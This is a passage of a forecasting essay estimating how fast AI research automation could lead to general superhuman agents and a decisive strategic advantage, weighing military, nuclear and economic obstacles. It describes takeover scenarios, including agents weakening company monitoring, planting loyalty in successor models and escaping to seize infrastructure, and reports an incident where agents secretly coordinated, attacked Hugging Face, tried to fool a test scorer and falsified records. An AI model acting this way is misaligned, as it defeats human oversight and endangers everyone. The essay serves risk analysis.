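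Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if computing power can easily replace people.

But frontier models also grew, so a test at close to full size used far more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu count how many of these tests a company could run, rather than its raw computing power, the price of a test rises faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on tests, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. On this measure, the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers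 are useless without extra tests.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming the number of full-size tests never changed. They had better data for the first version, but if that version were correct, its estimate shouldn't have changed when they accounted for the size of frontier models.

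Even with an elasticity below 1, research might speed up a lot before chips became the limit. If labour and computing power start out equal and are weighted equally, unlimited labour can only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.8, it can raise effort sixteenfold, which makes research about five times as fast if λ is 0.6. Davidson finds such a limit plausible, at several times today's pace. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but they don't test a limit that Anthropic hasn't reached yet.

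Tillman and Davidson also discuss a problem that even well-designed small experiments might not solve. Some of the most important algorithms, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), show their advantage only at large scale. An automated researcher testing ideas on tiny models could discard an equally important algorithm because it performed worse than the existing method at that size. If many of the remaining discoveries are like this, progress would slow unless training runs kept growing.

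### How the AI Futures Model simulates takeoff

The AI Futures Project's model focuses on research taste, because faster coding helps less and less once computing power limits the number of experiments. The main inputs are how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's (the forecasters all say about four times), how fast AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters estimated how fast AI's taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

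In the model's median case, published in December 2025, taste alone could not speed up successive doublings of AI's contribution to research, and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. But doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. Progress continues even in the simulations where doublings slow, because the simulated company keeps buying chips.

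A fast takeoff is more likely if the early milestones come soon. When the project kept only the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, its estimate rose from 17% to 35%. Automation has large effects in those simulations, so the coder arrives sooner and later progress is faster. The forecasters also assumed that AI that learns to code quickly would tend to learn taste quickly. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. He says that if the coder came late, companies would have far more chips by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

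Until August 2026, the forecasting model let the company benefit from a better algorithm as soon as AI had found it, although in reality the company has to train a new AI first. Adding this step made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. A two-month training run takes up only a small part of a year's progress, so the delay matters most late in the process, when a doubling is supposed to take a week.

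The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and partly because he expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

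Brendan Halstead made two opposing adjustments in August. To allow for faster chip production, he capped the time from the automated coder to the superhuman general agent at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each. He also gave a 25% chance that this period would last at least six months, in case real research includes a step that can't be hurried and that the model leaves out. Kokotajlo shifts his own forecast towards faster takeoffs, although he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when the automated coder will arrive. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than the exact inputs.

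The estimate depends heavily on judgement. Lifland raised the probability of a gap shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly to account for industrial effects that the model doesn't simulate, and this moved the median from more than three years to less than three. Those effects require new equipment and factories, so they could shorten a gap of several years but would do little to shorten one of six months.

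*AI 2027* describes the fast case, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The superhuman general agent comes before superintelligence, so the step from automated AI research to the agent can take only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At their later figure of 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. They warned that slower growth in chips and staff could delay the takeoff further, not counting AI's own help with the research.

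The project's November forecasts imply a similarly short gap. If a forecaster gives the automated AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and the superhuman general agent a 50% chance, then the agent also arrives before 2028 in five out of seven cases where the researcher does. According to Lifland and colleagues, a simple model of Davidson's also predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, which Davidson doesn't take for granted.

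### Whether AI research is enough to produce general ability

A fast loop shortens the gap only if better AI research soon produces AI that is better at law, medicine and management. The AI Futures Model assumes this. Tadepalli says that METR's findings have no bearing on this step, and that sceptics reject it more often than any other because they expect progress to stall before it spreads to other fields.

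The usual reason for expecting a stall is a shortage of data. An AI company can test a change to its training method on its own computers within hours or days, but a hospital may need years to learn whether a treatment plan worked, and it keeps the records private. An executive who reorganises a company never finds out what would have happened otherwise. If AI has to learn such work from real-world results, a million automated researchers can't make those results arrive sooner. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible for tasks with vague goals, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

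In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a version of the argument from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat, which takes data. Patel replies that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that learning methods tend to be useful far beyond the problem they were built for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models became useful in many other fields.

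Patel accepts that data has been important. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. People who know only machine learning can do that, so an automated AI researcher could too.

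This reply works well for pre-training, but it leaves out later training in the simulated workplaces that companies buy. If AI researchers could build these workplaces without experts in each job, companies would have little reason to buy them. An automated AI researcher might learn to build them from manuals and recordings, but nobody has shown that this would work for jobs where people can't explain how they make decisions.

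In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo said that weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research was making rapid progress, leaving AIs that learn quickly from all sorts of experience. People become competent lawyers after reading far less text than a language model is trained on, so much better learning must be possible. Kokotajlo had been less sure of the timing in December 2025, when he named learning from little data and learning continuously on the job as the two most plausible limits of current AI. He thought human-level versions of both might be only a few years away, but said he didn't know. He also suggested that a company could make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents.

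Davidson agrees that a shortage of data wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. But an AI that learns as efficiently as a person still needs some experience. Even a brilliant new surgeon has to operate on patients, and so would a machine, unless a simulation were good enough to replace real operations. Better learning could therefore reduce a ten-year wait for data to a few months, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

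Erdil's case for slower change starts with the loop itself. A software-only singularity requires the loop to continue through improvements of many factors of ten before it runs out, and he doesn't think the evidence makes that likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo can cite METR's findings as evidence of a strong start, but a doubling of the pace is much slower than what Erdil describes as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

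Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right about both dates, passing Patel's video-game test is a poor sign that general ability is close.

### How broad current AI is

AI's progress can be uneven across fields. In 2023, Patel recounts, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel takes this as a preview of AI research, where a company cares whether a new method works and has little need for a theory of why. He also admits that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's work. Computers can check answers in mathematics, and success there hasn't automatically made AI good at jobs where they can't check the results.

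The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

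Scores on tests like this often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success multiply by a constant factor each month. The odds rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, from 1:39 to roughly 7:10. Another 27-fold rise at the same rate would bring the score to 95% in late 2027. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the last projects may be the hardest. Still, the result is evidence against the view that AI is improving only at coding and mathematics, especially as much of the rise came before AI could do AI research without people.

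A score of 95% on the index wouldn't make an AI a superhuman general agent. Freelance projects come with a brief and a clear end, whereas an employee has to work out what the job requires, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues. The index also compares AI with ordinary professionals, while the agent has to match the best experts. But the AI Futures Project's definition gives the agent three months to prepare for a new set of jobs, so it could learn some of what it lacks from a company's records.

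Epoch AI tested models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six recent models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

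The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is a reason to be careful with forecasts that extrapolate a benchmark index to a superhuman general agent. METR's main measure of progress at Anthropic is a similar index. However, Epoch's sample is small, and its staff were judging work they know unusually well.

Today's AI has these failures, but the gap begins only when AI can do all of AI research. An AI that settles for its first attempt and can't recognise an important result can't do that, so a company would have to fix most of the weaknesses Epoch found before the gap began. The failures most likely to remain are in work that differs from research, such as editing a film or calming an angry client. Once the first AI can run AI research alone, forecasters would learn more about this gap by testing it on that kind of work than by taking any further measurement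 of how fast research is going.

### Fast, medium and slow ranges

The time from automated AI research to a superhuman general agent can be estimated by dividing the remaining progress by the pace of progress, then adding any wait for data that AI can't shorten. Suppose the remaining progress would take three years at the pace before AI helped. Patel expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. At that pace, the three years of progress would take six months. It would take one year at three times the old pace, and 21 months at 1.7 times, the estimated speedup from AI at Anthropic today. If hospitals, courts and factories then took another six months to supply the data AI needs, even the fastest case would take a year.

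| Range | Length of the gap | What it assumes | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Up to six months | The loop accelerates, and AI soon learns other work from little data | Kokotajlo; *AI 2027* |
| Medium | Six months to three years | Automated research is several times as fast, but chips, training runs or data hold it back | Patel; Lifland, before November 2026 |
| Slow | More than three years, perhaps over ten | The loop fades, or AI has to learn other work from slow, real-world results | Erdil; the Forecasting Research Institute's panel |

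Few of these people have forecast this gap directly, so most placements come from comparing their other dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder and the superhuman general agent were about a year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart. Subtracting eight months for the step from coding to research leaves roughly four months for Kokotajlo and a little over two years for Lifland. Lifland has since moved closer to the fast range. In 2025, he got his date for the agent by simply adding a year to his date for the superhuman coder.

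Christiano gives the fast range substantial weight, though it isn't his central forecast. He sees a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, an estimate Mowshowitz also reports. The rest of the automation of AI research, and everything after it, would have to happen within that year, so in those futures this gap can hardly last more than a few months. Davidson's uncertainty about the loop covers both the fast and medium ranges, and Tadepalli's doubts about data point to the slow one, but neither estimates the length of the gap.

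Erdil's place in the slow range is approximate. If AI research were fully automated in 2028, his median of 2040 for full automation would imply a 12-year gap, but full automation probably includes physical work that a superhuman general agent doesn't have to do. He may also expect AI research to be automated much later than 2028, which would make his gap shorter. The same is true of the institute's panel.

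The medium range fits the evidence best, and about a year is a reasonable middle estimate. The fast range requires a strong loop and almost no obstacle from data, and there is little evidence for either. The slow range requires progress to stay narrow even while automated research runs several times as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance work in just over a year. The slow range is still a serious possibility, because most of that work has clear instructions, and the superhuman general agent must also succeed at tasks for which nobody can write them.

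## Judge when an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage

A superhuman general agent could plan a war as well as the best generals but have no army. It would run on a company's computers, in a building that a government could cut off from the power grid. To overpower humanity, it would need a decisive strategic advantage. How long it would take to gain one depends on how capable the system is, what it controls, and who resists it.

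### Bostrom's concept

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) quotes his definition: an actor's lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor can be a country, a company or an AI. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog series on how an actor might get such a lead, connects the term to Bostrom's older idea of a singleton, a permanent world order with a single decision-maker at the top. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton and dictate the future.

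Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. In the late 1940s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but the plan never got past a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower later recoiled from the number of deaths such a war would cause. In the blog series, an advantage is decisive only if the actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and might plausibly choose to. That definition makes sense for democracies, which gain little power from a weapon they would never use. Bostrom's is more useful for AI, because the chance that a system has hostile aims needs a separate estimate.

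The idea of a decisive strategic advantage dates from a time when many researchers imagined AI going from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which would leave the first such system without a serious rival. According to the blog series, that progress will probably take months or years with today's methods. Several projects could then advance together, making a decisive lead less likely.

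### Strategically superhuman agents

Under a 2025 proposal, forecasters would track "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which can plan and act against opposition better than the strongest human teams. This takes the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. According to the proposal, existential risk from AI agents does not begin until they match people at this, but probably begins soon afterwards.

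An AI could reach this milestone before it becomes a superhuman general agent. A superhuman general agent must beat the best people at everything, not only strategy, and some of the other skills, such as film editing, may be harder for AI to learn. The reverse order is also possible in principle, since an AI that improved itself very quickly inside a data centre would have little chance to practise on living people. The proposal's author doubts that this would hold it back for long.

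An AI's strategic ability depends on its circumstances, so one sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power, however well it plans. One commenter described a small agent on a laptop, with bad aims and no limits on its behaviour, and assumed that humanity would survive it. The author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman unless it also has the resources to compete with the strongest human groups. The commenter doubted that even those groups are very powerful without many resources, but agreed that an AI with superhuman strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

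A similar point came up in an older debate about whether a country with technology decades ahead of its rivals' could conquer the world. A commenter argued that if someone sent the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, its ability to make war would collapse, because the trade and supply networks it relied on wouldn't exist yet, leaving its advanced weapons short of fuel and spare parts.

The most interesting objection is that AI advisers would also make the best human groups more capable, so an agent would have to be stronger to beat them. People might stay ahead indefinitely by improving their own tools. The author accepts this in principle but doesn't count on it, since an AI could use most of the same tools, except for changes to people themselves, such as brain implants. That answer seems right if people's advisers share the agent's aims or can't match its ability. But if the advisers are trustworthy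 and as capable as the agent, people have the added advantage of starting with the factories, the money and legal authority.

The proposal concedes that the milestone is about as vague as the others. It is still a better guide to danger than a list of jobs AI can do, because forecasters using it must consider what the system could do against opposition.

### Chips, money, helpers and factories

An agent first needs computing power. A company might run it on hundreds of thousands of chips, but an escaped copy would have to steal or rent its own. New capacity takes time to build. Sytsma cites 15 months to five and a half years for data centres and two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories. An agent that appeared in 2028 would therefore have to rely almost entirely on chips that already existed or were on order to gain a decisive advantage before 2030.

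Money is probably the easiest of these to get. An AI agent could earn it through online work or trading, and the company that owns the agent may already be spending billions on its behalf. But spending money in the physical world requires people to sign contracts and deliver goods, and some of them would ask who the buyer was.

Human helpers could do much of the physical work before robots can. Kokotajlo suggested to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. He also thinks car factories could switch to making robots, which use similar components, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Without legal or commercial delays, this could be quick by industrial standards, but it would still take months at least and be very hard to hide.

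A government could also step in. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want. Routes led by the head of an AI company alone account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it. A misaligned AI working in secret might be harder to notice than an ambitious executive, but the same government could intervene once the AI began buying factories or weapons.

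### Rival AI systems

A leading AI system also has to deal with those owned by other companies and countries. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes the case for expecting rivals to keep one another in check. The argument is that if growth is continuous and projects trade with and steal from one another, some will always be only slightly behind the leader and will form coalitions against it.

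Kokotajlo disagreed. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a four-month lead equals between three and 33 years of progress at the old rate. However, he also wrote that one of the original post's key arguments had an important flaw, and he advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best. The arithmetic holds only if the leader stays four months ahead. If AI speeds up copying and spying as much as it speeds up research, the lead could shrink to a few weeks.

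In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) applied similar reasoning to today's companies. As of June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. If automated research made progress much faster, a lead of a few months could give one company AI vastly more powerful than its competitors', and nothing else might be able to defend against it. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

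Close competition doesn't guarantee safety either. Cotra expects every major military to become dependent on AI, because only AI will be fast enough to defend against other countries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments. They would need a way to make a deal and trust each other to keep it, which is hard for strangers with different aims. But each might prefer control of half of the world to its present position, and similar training could help them predict each other.

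### Armed states

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) gives the most detailed case that this gap is long. Steckler, a former US Army company commander, thinks people who worry about AI takeover skip too quickly over the step where AI defeats an army. He sees three ways this could happen: the AI takes control of existing weapons, builds its own, or persuades or frightens armed forces into standing down.

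Most US military equipment would be hard for an AI to take over because it is under guard, offline and operated by people. The military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's military drones have human pilots, and people have to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult.

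Armed forces would therefore have to replace much of their equipment before an AI could turn it against them, and they replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, found that these leaders also worried about slow adoption. Many of them thought that the ability to absorb AI would matter more than the technology itself.

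Steckler argues that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but would be unlikely to overcome them all. This argument is persuasive for an AI not much better than human experts but weaker for one that is far better, because the obstacles aren't independent. A system able to deceive a defence ministry about one weapons programme could probably deceive it about the next. The AI would also need only one of the three routes, so closing two would not be enough. The third route worries people who accept everything Steckler says about helicopters, because two million soldiers would not stop an AI if they obeyed a corrupted chain of command.

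### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for the view that AI could soon dominate the world. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why in a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear strike and still hit back with devastating force. As long as it has one, a rival can't safely threaten its survival, however far ahead the rival is in other ways. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet there are clear limits to what it can make Russia do.

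An attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the links between leaders and their weapons, or building defences that stop the missiles. Submarines make the first especially hard because the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one could lose.

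Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an AI has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. If the chance for each were 99%, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the AI would need a 99.9% chance for each.

An attacker could never test these figures, because it can't rehearse a surprise attack on the actual target. Nor could it rehearse an attack on command networks, which the interview treats as probably the more plausible use of AI. AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker must search for missile launchers on trucks, but the defender could use decoys and nets, drive the launchers faster or jam sensors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI may improve an attacker's chances a lot without providing the near-certainty the attacker would need.

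Pruet and colleagues do see a danger if AI improves faster than countries can adapt. A country might not know that its launchers had become easy to find if a rival had simply got better at analysing existing satellite data. It would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield, and would have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and new US Navy submarines would face detection methods that would otherwise have arrived long after their planned retirement. Even in this example, most of the danger comes in the 2030s.

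This is a strong argument against the idea that one country's AI will let it disarm another before 2030, but it applies less well to an AI acting for itself. A misaligned AI wouldn't share Eisenhower's horror at the death toll, and the threat of destroyed cities might not deter it, although it would still need data centres and power stations to survive. It might also have no reason to attack another country. It could instead mislead the ministers it advises, and deterrence only protects a government from enemies abroad, since a government can't threaten to bomb its own capital.

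Nuclear states might also act before anyone has an advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* cites the argument that a country that believed a rival was about to gain one would have a strong reason to sabotage the rival's AI projects, by hacking or force. Data centres are easy targets. Such an attack could delay the milestone by years, but it could also start a war.

### When a lead compounds

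Sytsma's model describes a slower route, in which one side outgrows the other. It tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Using AI teaches its developers how to improve it, better AI gets used more, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it.

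When hardware isn't scarce, a lead grows by itself if

learning from use × extra use from better AI > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the usage gap closes

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both terms on the left are 0.9 and both closing rates are 0.2 a year, so the left side is 0.81, the right side is 0.04, and the lead compounds. In another, where AI progress has stalled, the left side is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, the right side is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and the follower catches up. A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can use its higher income to buy more of whatever is scarce.

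Across 4,000 simulations, the gap between the leader and the follower eventually closed in about 20%. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of these cases, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop. Acting early to restrict the leader's technology and hardware helped, but once the leader was five times as rich, even the strongest attempt prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of those without one.

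These percentages aren't real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks from a uniform distribution between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five in eight simulations had an intelligence explosion by construction. Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its owners want, and leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military dominance.

Even with an intelligence explosion, outgrowing a rival a hundredfold usually takes about a decade from the start of the race, so an AI that gained a decisive strategic advantage before 2030 would almost certainly do it by taking over chips, companies and armies that people had already built.

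### Christiano's scenario

In November 2026, Christiano described how an AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario. A group of AI agents inside a leading company goes rogue and gains effective control of the company. The agents copy themselves outside it, and billions of copies of superhumanly capable AI take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet. They then overthrow the US government.

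Running billions of copies is a stretch for existing hardware, though not absurd. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, so even one billion copies would require each chip to run about 200 at once. The scenario doesn't depend on the exact number. A few million copies that worked around the clock and cooperated well would outnumber the staff of any intelligence agency.

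Christiano attributes much of the danger to AI companies' weak security. He told Patel that if a company noticed a problem and tried to hold back a powerful model, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods for building it, so slowing down would have a serious downside. He also thinks the companies' methods for assessing risk are too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the top priority is to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

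His one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year covers this gap, because it is for a system that people could hardly hope to control. In his forecast, the superhuman general agent and the decisive strategic advantage therefore arrive almost together. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) supports this by arguing that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to AI that substantially surpasses people in every field, including war. In the board game Go, AI took a year to progress from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

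Go is an unusually favourable example, since a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play itself millions of times. Nobody can simulate the Chinese navy or the US Congress that well. Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be more than people could handle. That is more plausible for hacking, where practice systems closely resemble real ones, than for hunting submarines. He also gives the least detail about the step that Steckler considers hardest, going from controlling computer networks to defeating people with guns.

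### The shortcut through AI development

An AI could start working toward a decisive strategic advantage without being good at everything. An automated AI researcher might be mediocre at diplomacy and war, but it would work inside the company that builds its successors and have access to their training. If it were misaligned, it could try to make those successors loyal to its own aims, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

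Cotra sets out the steps in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026). Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. They weaken the security and monitoring that might expose them, bring in newer models, and try to make those models loyal to the group. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controls the company and the development of future systems. If governments and armed forces also depend on those systems by then, the group may be able to seize hard power.

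Cotra wrote in August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step toward a takeover within six months. The later steps could take much longer, though some readers took the claim as a forecast of a takeover within six months. One reader listed possible ways for AI to take power, from robot armies to nuclear threats, and thought most of them wouldn't be available that soon.

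The article responded to an incident in July. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up their own chances on the test to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

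These agents were below every milestone from the automated coder upwards, so large-scale unauthorised cooperation doesn't require any of those milestones. They were nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. They were trying to get a better score, they gained no lasting power, and Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Cotra nevertheless felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover. That comparison is about the agents' tendencies, such as how many cooperate and how willing they are to deceive. They had made almost no progress towards the physical capabilities needed for a takeover.

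Steckler quotes Cotra's last step as an example of what he doubts, and he is right that control of an AI company isn't control of an army. But how much a delay helps depends on who controls AI development. If people still do, ten years of slow military modernisation give them ten years to find and fix misaligned systems. A hidden group of agents in control could instead spend those years waiting for armies to buy the models it has corrupted. The point of no return could then come years before the agents gain a decisive strategic advantage, and before any superhuman general agent exists.

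### Weeks, years or never

The gap could be a matter of weeks if, when the superhuman general agent arrived, misaligned agents already controlled the company's computers and monitoring, and officials already relied on the company's models to interpret intelligence and draft orders. The new system would then need little more than obedience from existing institutions. A very fast takeoff could also shorten the gap, because the first superhuman general agent might be obsolete within a month and its successors far more capable than any human opponent.

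An AI that had to wait for a new generation of military drones, a large robot workforce or its own data centres would probably need between one and five years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even with willing human help. Rivals of similar strength would lengthen the wait, as would a government that noticed and restricted the AI company.

The gap could also last indefinitely. People might use trustworthy AI systems, roughly as capable as any hostile one, to guard networks and check one another's work. They might also keep control of weapons themselves and hide their submarines well enough that no attacker could be confident of finding them all. A superhuman general agent could then exist for decades without being able to take over. This would last only as long as people kept making those choices, and competition between countries would push them to hand more control to AI.

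Nobody has measured this gap, and unlike the earlier ones it has no trend to extrapolate. A reasonable estimate is about a 25% chance that it lasts less than three months, 25% that it lasts three months to two years, and 50% that it lasts longer, including forever. The case for a short gap rests on Christiano's and Cotra's arguments that much of the process could happen inside an AI company, while the case for a long one rests on the physical and military obstacles. The estimate also assumes that armed forces keep adopting AI at roughly their usual pace. If a major power put frontier models in charge of its weapons in 2028, the chance of a gap shorter than three months would be much higher than 25%.

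## Combine the gaps into latest arrival dates and probabilities

If near-term risk means that an AI able to gain a decisive strategic advantage arrives before 2030, the latest useful date for an earlier milestone is the end of 2029 minus all the estimated gaps that follow it. A milestone that arrives after that date may still lead to a catastrophe, but the risk would not count as near-term. If extinction itself has to happen before 2030, the reader also has to subtract the time the AI would take to seize power and kill everyone.

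### Latest dates in three cases

The table shows a fast, a medium and a slow case. The numbers at the top of each column are the gaps, in months, from coder to researcher, researcher to general agent, and general agent to decisive strategic advantage.

| Latest useful date for | Fast (3, 4, 5) | Medium (12, 12, 12) | Slow (24, 48, 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | End of 2028 | End of 2026 | End of 2019 |
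| Automated AI researcher | End of March 2029 | End of 2027 | End of 2021 |
| Superhuman general agent | End of July 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2025 |
| Decisive strategic advantage | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |

In the fast case, an AI company could still depend on its human programmers in late December 2028, and an AI able to overpower everyone could exist a year later. In the slow case, the latest arrival date for every milestone has already passed. With gaps that long, even an automated coder that appeared in 2027 wouldn't lead to a decisive strategic advantage until 2037.

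In early December 2026, the medium case's deadline for the automated coder is less than four weeks away, and Kokotajlo estimated in August that the coder would arrive in 2028. But the deadline for the automated AI researcher is the end of 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect the researcher by then. If they're right, the first gap, between coder and researcher, will be shorter than 12 months, and missing the coder's deadline won't matter. A reader who already has a date for the researcher can ignore the coder's row.

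If takeoff were fast but the general agent then needed four years to build factories and wait for armies to modernise, the researcher would have had to arrive by the end of August 2025.

Adding the median lengths of the gaps usually gives too short a total, because a gap can last far longer than its median but can't last less than zero months. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to last 4, 12 or 60 months. Their medians add up to 24 months. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals, with a median of 64 months, and the chance that both gaps fit into 24 months is only four in nine. If the two gaps are always the same length, the possible totals are 8, 24 and 120 months. The median is then 24 months, and the chance of fitting into 24 months is two in three.

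### From a 75% headline to a 3% risk

Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that an automated AI researcher arrives before 2030, with 50% for mid-2027, 15% for mid-2028 and 10% for mid-2029. The forecaster also gives a 40% chance that going from there to a decisive strategic advantage takes 9 months, a 30% chance that it takes 24 months and a 30% chance that it takes 96 months. Each of these durations is the sum of the last two gaps in one column above.

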